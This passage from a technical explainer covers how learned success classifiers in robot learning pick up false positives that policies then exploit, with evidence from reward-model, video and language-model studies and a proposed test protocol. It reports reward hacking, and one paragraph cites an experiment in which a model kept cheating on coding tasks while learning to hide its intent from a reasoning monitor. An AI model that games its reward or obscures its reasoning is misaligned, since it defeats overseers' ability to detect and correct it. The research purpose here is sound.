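Although their main results use uniform sampling, Ma and colleagues also describe choosing old negatives by how wrong the classifier was about them when they arrived. This would be risky for VICE, because real successes also get high scores and would fill the store with wrong labels. A person's answers are safer, so when a person rejects a high-scoring image in Singh and colleagues' procedure, the algorithm could put it in a permanent store.

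In the mug example, rejected images would be enough to break the cycle even if they made up only 5% of the negatives. With that 5% divided equally between F1 and F2, each false positive scores 0.29 while G scores 0.67. These scores don't change as the run gets longer, and no real success enters the store unless the person makes a mistake. The person who rejects an image of an overhanging mug can also find and delete similar photographs among the success examples, which removes the cause of this particular cycle.

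### Mode collapse on the bookshelf

An image generator suffers from *mode collapse* when it produces only one kind of image even though the real images show several. When Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on large collections of photographs, the GANs soon collapsed without the gradient penalty but trained stably with it. A policy likewise collapses if it settles on one kind of success even though the examples show others.

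In Singh and colleagues' shelving task, placing the book in any empty slot counts as a success. Suppose half the success examples show the left slot and half the right, but the policy always uses the left one. If it spends half its time at the start and half with the book in place, the left slot scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The right slot scores 1 because the policy never visits it, so it is missing from the negatives. Retraining therefore discourages the policy from using only one slot. However, the policy benefits only if it sometimes tries the right slot. If it then switches completely, the scores reverse and it starts cycling between two correct answers.

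Some reward formulas penalize collapse less than others. Chirra and colleagues list the divergence (measure of difference) that each formula comes from. The *backward Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages log(pπ/pE) over what the policy does. It is high if the policy does things the examples rarely show, but an unused slot adds nothing directly. The *forward* version averages log(pE/pπ) over the examples, so it becomes infinite if the policy never uses a slot that appears in the examples.

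Take two policies and count only where each book ends up. One always uses the left slot. The other uses each slot 30% of the time and drops the remaining 40% of the books. The examples show each slot 49% of the time, and the other 2% are mistaken photographs of a dropped book. The policy with the lower divergence is the better match:

| Reward (x is the log density ratio) | Divergence | One slot, no drops | Both slots, 40% dropped |
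|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | Backward Kullback–Leibler | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| −x·exp(x) | Forward Kullback–Leibler | Infinite | 0.42 |

Only log D − log(1 − D) favours the policy that uses one slot. VICE is in the same family, because its reward plus the bonus for varied actions equals this formula for its own discriminator. Favouring one slot is right for shelving books, because the policy that uses both slots drops 40% of them.

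The divergences describe what a formula favours overall, but the policy learns from the reward it gets in each round. Suppose it puts 99% of the books in the left slot and 1% in the right, and the examples are evenly split. Then log D − log(1 − D) is 4.6 higher for the right slot than for the left. The difference is 3.5 for −log(1 − D) and only 1.1 for log D, so log D draws the policy towards a neglected slot least strongly of the three. The formula −x·exp(x) gives a reward of about −196 for the right slot and +0.35 for the left. Based on its divergence, it should guard against collapse, but it severely punishes the first attempts to use the right slot.

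A policy that has learned to use only the left slot has to carry every book there, even when the arm starts on the right, and it fails if that slot is full. Singh and colleagues' policy avoided these problems because it tended to choose the nearest slot and so used both.

Collapse matters most when variety is part of the task. In Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the policy trained only to win a judge's approval gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the stories people wrote. An ominous story can be acceptable on its own, but a writing program that produces little else has failed. Their discriminator kept the mix of tones closer to that of the human stories because it could detect anything the policy did too often.

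When any success is acceptable, a collapsed policy can be as good as a varied one. If the left slot is always empty and easy to reach, a policy that always uses it succeeds as often as one that divides the books evenly between the slots, and has only one movement to learn. The higher score for the right slot is then a drawback because it can draw the policy from a reliable solution to one it performs less well. If the left slot will sometimes be full, the simplest remedy is to fill it in some practice attempts. The policy can then succeed in those attempts only by learning to use the right slot, whatever the reward formula.

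## Whether false positives are removed or only moved

Keeping old negatives in the training data stops the classifier from forgetting a false positive it has corrected, but the policy may find another. Singh and colleagues write that VICE can overcome classifier exploitation without querying a person. However, VICE's negatives cover only states its policies have visited, so its protection against exploitation depends on how the classifier scores unvisited states.

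### The case for removal

The argument that retraining removes false positives has four premises:

1. Training moves the policy towards states that the classifier overrates.
2. The states the policy visits become negatives.
3. Retraining on these negatives lowers their scores.
4. Stored negatives keep the scores low after the policy has moved on.

If all four hold, each false positive can attract the policy only once. Suppose the classifier scores a blocked lens at 0.99, a mug behind the coaster at 0.95, an overhanging mug at 0.90 and a mug on the coaster at 0.85. The policy blocks the lens in round one, pushes the mug behind the coaster in round two and leaves it overhanging in round three. After each round, retraining lowers that false positive's score to nearly zero, and the score stays there, so in round four the real success has the highest score. In general, if there are N false positives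 that the classifier can distinguish from success, and it retains everything it has learned, the policy can spend at most N rounds on them.

The bound also assumes that real successes keep a higher score than ordinary failures, which balanced batches mostly ensure, and that lowering one score does not raise another. A table with a separate entry for each state satisfies the second assumption, but a neural network uses the same weights for every image, so correcting the score of one image can create an error in the score of another.

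### Why the bound says little about images

The number of possible colour images of 48 by 48 pixels has more than 16,000 digits. The arm can produce only a tiny fraction of them, but moving the gripper a millimetre in front of the lens gives a new one. If the classifier had to train on each image the arm can produce before rejecting it, N would be so large that the bound would be useless.

The bound is useful only if the classifier generalises. If a few thousand images of a blocked lens teach it to reject all other such images, N is the number of kinds of exploit, which could be small. But nobody knows in advance how many kinds there are or how broadly the classifier will generalise from examples of each. It might learn to reject any image in which the gripper fills most of the view, or only images with a dark patch on the left, in which case the policy can fool it by blocking the lens from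 the right.

The best measurements of this come from models that score text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models for chatbot answers on texts altered to raise their scores, a method called *adversarial training*. They then attacked the models with several kinds of edit. An attack succeeded if, within 512 editing steps, it made a rejected answer score higher than the preferred one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

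| Altered texts in training | Random typos and word changes | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Typos and word changes | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Training on one kind of edit helped most against that kind and less against the others. No method did much to stop plausible word swaps, though the combined training raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. In some cases, training against one kind of edit made the model slightly more vulnerable to another. When Tamber and colleagues trained a search-ranking model on inserted sentences, the success rate of such insertions fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rose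 from 97.9% to 100%, and the swaps needed fewer steps.

The success rates are high partly because the attacks had so many steps. Tamber and colleagues warn that the same models look much more robust under a weaker attack, so finding few exploits may only mean that the search was short. A robot arm is also more limited than these attacks, which could change any word, because it can produce only images that the physics of the table allows.

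A hardened reward model can produce a better policy even when many of its false positives remain. Tamber and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter language model once with the ordinary reward model and once with the one hardened by combined training. Another language model, used as a judge, chose answers from the policy trained with the hardened reward model in about 46% of comparisons, and answers from the other policy in 39% to 43%.

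*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for answers the reward model overrates, adds about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected answers, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, and training stopped. This suggests that N can be very small against one way of searching, but Tamber and colleagues note that the paper didn't test the resulting models against the standard attacks.

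### False positives that retraining misses

A false positive that no policy has reached is never added to the training data as a negative example. Suppose the classifier would accept an upside-down mug on the coaster, but the arm has only ever pushed the mug upright. Retraining does not correct that score. The error does no harm until a later policy learns to tip the mug over.

Whether a policy finds such an error depends partly on how often it produces the trigger by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic checkers that reward language models, describes a test on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty checkers. A checker that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a checker that accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often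 the policy produced the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by how much reward the trigger added. The policy didn't exploit an error that worked only half the time, because the error added too little reward.

Finding a false positive of this kind requires more exploration, which can come from varied starting positions, a bonus for unusual actions, or several policies trained separately. These methods make it more likely that a policy finds the upside-down mug during training, when the classifier can still learn from it, but they don't guarantee that every false positive will turn up.

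A forgotten false positive was used as a negative in earlier training, but its score has since risen again, as in the cycling example. Fixing it requires keeping past negatives for retraining, preferably in a permanent store of images that a person has rejected.

False positives are harder to remove when the object is hidden. Suppose the arm holds its gripper between the camera and the coaster. The image is the same whether the mug is behind the gripper or at the far end of the table, so the classifier must give both states the same score. If 20% of the user's photographs show the gripper covering a correctly placed mug, and the policy spends half its time covering an empty coaster, the optimal classifier gives that image a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29. Retraining has lowered the false positive's score, but a real success behind the gripper also scores 0.29.

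More negatives and a longer memory can't separate two identical images, and neither can a person who sees only the image. The classifier needs information from another source, such as a second camera or a weight sensor under the coaster. If the arm can move out of the way, a simpler remedy is for the user to remove the photographs in which the gripper covers the mug. The best score for a covered coaster is then zero, so the arm has to withdraw to earn the reward.

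An accidental feature of the success examples causes a different problem. Suppose the gripper is raised in all 80 photographs. A frozen classifier may accept any image with a raised gripper, so the policy raises the gripper regardless of where the mug is. After retraining, raised grippers appear among both the success examples and the negatives, so the classifier has to use another difference. That may be the position of the mug, but it may also be the direction of the handle, which points left in most of the photographs. In that case retraining has only moved the false positive, because the policy can raise the gripper and turn the handle to the left.

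Even if the classifier learns the mug's position, it may still require a raised gripper. The user needs to supply examples with the gripper in different positions, just as a bookshelf task needs examples that show more than one slot. Human labels on the robot's own successes also help, but the highest-scoring images would mostly show raised grippers, so the person should also check some images chosen at random.

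Good scores on familiar data don't rule out false positives elsewhere. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward models on an expert's behaviour in simple grid worlds and Atari games, with the true reward as the label. In one grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true one on its training data but relied on an accidental correlation, so it gave very different values when the environment changed.

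### Retraining a reward model for video

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, September 2026) compared fixed and retrained reward models for a program that generates short videos from written prompts. The reward models score the generator's internal representation of a video, which is faster than producing every frame first.

With a fixed reward model, the average score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 training steps, while the share of test videos that a standard benchmark classified as moving fell from 68% to 28% and its measure of image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Halfway through training, the reward model scored generated videos 0.753 on average and real ones 0.554. Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator producing videos outside the range the reward model was trained on.

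Retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output didn't solve the problem by itself. The share of moving videos rose to 84% at step 350, then fell to 71% at step 400 and 17% at step 450. With a lower learning rate for the generator, the share fell from 90% at step 300 to 19% at step 750. The benchmark's scores for consistency between frames went up in both cases, because the frames of a video that barely moves are nearly identical.

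This looks like a false positive that moved, but the generator's objective probably contributed. The objective set a target score of 0.9, while the retrained reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55. The generator never reached the target, so training on the reward kept changing it even when its videos scored as well as real ones.

Su and colleagues' method, CORE, adds two *anchors* to the generator's training. The first stops the reward from affecting training once a generated video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of the generator's steps. The second is a penalty that keeps the generated video's features close to the real one's. In the main results, 87% of the videos were moving at step 600. The appendix gives 82% and 85% for two strengths of the penalty, also far from a collapse.

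The evidence for lasting stability is weaker than these figures suggest, because CORE's generator had received at most about 300 updates by step 600, according to the training schedule in the appendix. The slower run without anchors had received about 550 by the time it reached 19%. A fairer comparison starts three runs from the same partly trained model. The share of moving videos ended at 57% with the target of 0.9 and at 69% with the real video's score as the target. Adding the penalty raised it to between 82% and 85%.

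### Resemblance and quality

Su and colleagues also changed what the reward model learns. If all real videos are positives and all generated ones are negatives, the labels contain no information about quality. A generated video with excellent movement is labelled worse than a dull, motionless real one. The reward model can fit these labels by detecting a faint artefact that no viewer would notice. Its score then measures resemblance to real videos, as the density ratio does, and the generator learns to remove the artefact without improving the videos.

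They therefore included real videos labelled as poor, for instance because the motion was unstable. Let ℓ be the log-odds of a video's score and softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). The reward model's loss is then

softplus(ℓ(generated) − ℓ(good)) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ(poor) − ℓ(good))

The first term trains the reward model to score good real videos above generated ones. If the two become indistinguishable, the model can do no better than score them equally, and the term provides no further training signal. The second term still trains the model to score good real videos above poor ones. Since both are real, the model can't reduce this term by detecting signs that a video was generated.

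The experiments don't show how much the poor videos contributed. Su and colleagues say that CORE differs from the runs without anchors only in the generator's objective, so those runs presumably used the poor videos too and collapsed anyway. A run with the anchors but without the poor videos would have settled the question.

In VICE, all the positives show the finished task, so resembling them is a better sign of success than resembling a real video is of quality. Still, photographs of failures from the same session as the success examples would serve the same purpose as the poor real videos.

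### Errors that policy and classifier share

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other without getting closer to the intended goal, and may end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them. In one experiment it describes, a monitor detected cheating on programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the monitor's judgement became part of the reward, the model kept cheating but learned to write reasoning that hid its intentions.

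Wang and colleagues recommend tying the evaluator to human preferences or making it compete against the policy. VICE does both to some extent. Its success examples come from a person, and its labels depend on where an image came from, not on the classifier's output. The classifier's mistakes therefore aren't fed back to it as training labels.

Competition between the classifier and the policy doesn't help, however, when neither can improve by changing. Suppose the gripper covers the coaster in every photograph, and the policy learns to cover it in every attempt. If the images match, the best classifier gives them all 0.5 and is 50% accurate. No change to the classifier would reduce its loss, and no change to the policy would raise its reward. Training has succeeded by these measures, even if the mug is still at the far end of the table. Only information from outside the loop can reveal the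 mistake, so human preferences matter more here than competition.

### A classifier that works once and one that can be reused

A classifier can guide one policy to success and still have many false positives. During training, it only has to be roughly right about the states the policy is likely to reach next. If it's wrong, the next round of retraining corrects it. Once the classifier is frozen, it has to be right about every state a new policy might reach, without retraining to correct its errors.

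McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They learned reward functions from comparisons between short recordings of behaviour, while training a policy on each reward function as it changed. Then they froze each reward function, trained new policies on it from scratch and evaluated those policies with the true reward.

In an experiment with a simulated running cheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy practised in total, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original policy got better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward got worse. The recordings from the longest training runs showed mostly good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learned too little about how to get from clumsy movement to good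 running, which a new policy has to learn to do.

Another experiment had two rooms, with a true reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy spent most of its time there, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave states there very high rewards. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no true reward. When the reward was the average of five models, each trained on a different sample of the data, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The individual models made different errors in the outer room, so the average had fewer extreme values. Averaging is a precaution that VICE could also take with few extra resources, though the evidence for it comes from a very small environment.

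*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports more encouraging results about reuse. Its method repaired faulty hand-written rewards over several rounds. One of these rewarded high average speed on a motorway, which led self-driving cars to block the entrance ramp so that nobody else could join. In each round, the method trained a policy on the current reward, compared that policy's attempts with those of a reference policy, and learned a correction that mostly lowered the reward for the worse attempts. It kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds in the training data.

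They then trained new policies on the repaired rewards. On traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing, these policies were close to the best possible. Training for longer gave the same or better results on the first two tasks, but on insulin dosing, performance eventually got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the policies had during the repair. The repaired reward was safe to optimise only up to a point, presumably because further training led the policy to errors that nobody had corrected.

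Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a limited guarantee. If the comparisons contain no mistakes, cover every possible pair of attempts by the two policies and fit the repaired reward, among other conditions, then a policy that doesn't change from one round to the next is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem doesn't give the number of rounds needed to reach such a policy. The experiments simulated correct comparisons using the true reward, but VICE's automatic labels contain mistakes because they mark the policy's successes as failures.

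A new policy trained on VICE's final classifier may also fail without finding a false positive. If the classifier was trained with fresh negatives only, its scores level out once the original policy matches the success examples, so they may give the new policy too little direction. A classifier meant for reuse should be trained on negatives from the whole run, with known successes removed.

This doesn't matter if the user only wants the policy and is willing to discard the classifier. But *DrS* (2024) argues that a learned reward can be more useful than the policy when conditions change. If the table becomes more slippery, the old policy's movements may no longer work, but a sound classifier can still recognise a mug on the coaster and be used to train a new policy.

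### How to test for removal

The success rate alone can't show whether false positives have gone. Luo and colleagues saw task success and wrong-object failures rise together. A direct test needs a reliable record of what happened, from a person at the table or an extra camera that the classifier doesn't use. The test has five steps:

1. In each round, just before retraining, people check the highest-scoring image from each of a sample of attempts. They also check some random images to find successes that score low.
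2. They put every false positive they find into a *regression set*, a collection of past mistakes for testing later classifiers. Half of these images stay out of the classifier's training, because a low score on the other half may be due to memorisation.
3. After the last round, the experimenter freezes the classifier and trains new policies on it from several random starting points, known as seeds. Some of them should train for longer than the original policy did.
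4. People check the highest-scoring images from each new policy in the same way.
5. The experimenter reports two figures for every round: the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of checked failures that the classifier accepts, and the *recurrence rate*, which is the share of the held-out regression set that it accepts.

A classifier accepts an image when it scores the image above a threshold. VICE's scores fall as the policy improves, so with a fixed threshold the false-positive rate would fall too. Each classifier should therefore have its own threshold, for example the one at which it accepts 90% of a separate set of confirmed successes. The timing of the checks also matters, because right after retraining the classifier has just trained on the policy's latest mistakes and will probably reject them. Its remaining weaknesses only show up after the policy has trained against it for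 a while.

One new policy isn't enough. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment on maths problems in which the policy's performance collapsed in only five of ten runs, mostly because it had learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. A single run would have missed the problem half the time. If each new policy has a one-in-five chance of finding a particular exploit, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five will miss it.

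The following figures are invented. Two robots each train with VICE for ten rounds, and people check enough images in each round to find 200 failures:

| Measurement (invented) | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate before retraining, round 1 | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate before retraining, round 5 | 12% | 37% |
| False-positive rate before retraining, round 10 | 2% | 35% |
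| Same images after retraining, round 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Recurrence rate, round 10 | 2% | 3% |
| False-positive rates of five new policies | 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% | 4%, 29%, 33%, 38%, 41% |

Robot B's policy continues to find new exploits in every round, so its false positives have only moved. Four of the five new policies confirm this. The fifth had a rate of 4%, so testing a single new policy could have given the wrong impression. Measuring only after retraining would also be misleading, because both classifiers would then appear almost free of false positives. The recurrence rates are nearly the same too, because both classifiers still reject the old exploits.

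For robot A, most of the false positives that these policies can reach seem to be gone. The 2% in round 10 is four images out of 200, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. If all four show the same trick, they may be the start of a new exploit, and training should continue. The result applies only to policies trained under similar conditions for a similar time.

Robot B's recurrence rate was 3%, so storing more negatives would do little. The robot needs more varied success examples, hand-labelled near-misses or another sensor, depending on what people see in the accepted failures. If the rate had been 60%, the main problem would have been forgetting, and storing more negatives would have been the obvious remedy. If the new policies had failed the task with low scores throughout, the classifier would have been giving them too little guidance, and making it stricter would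 have made that worse.
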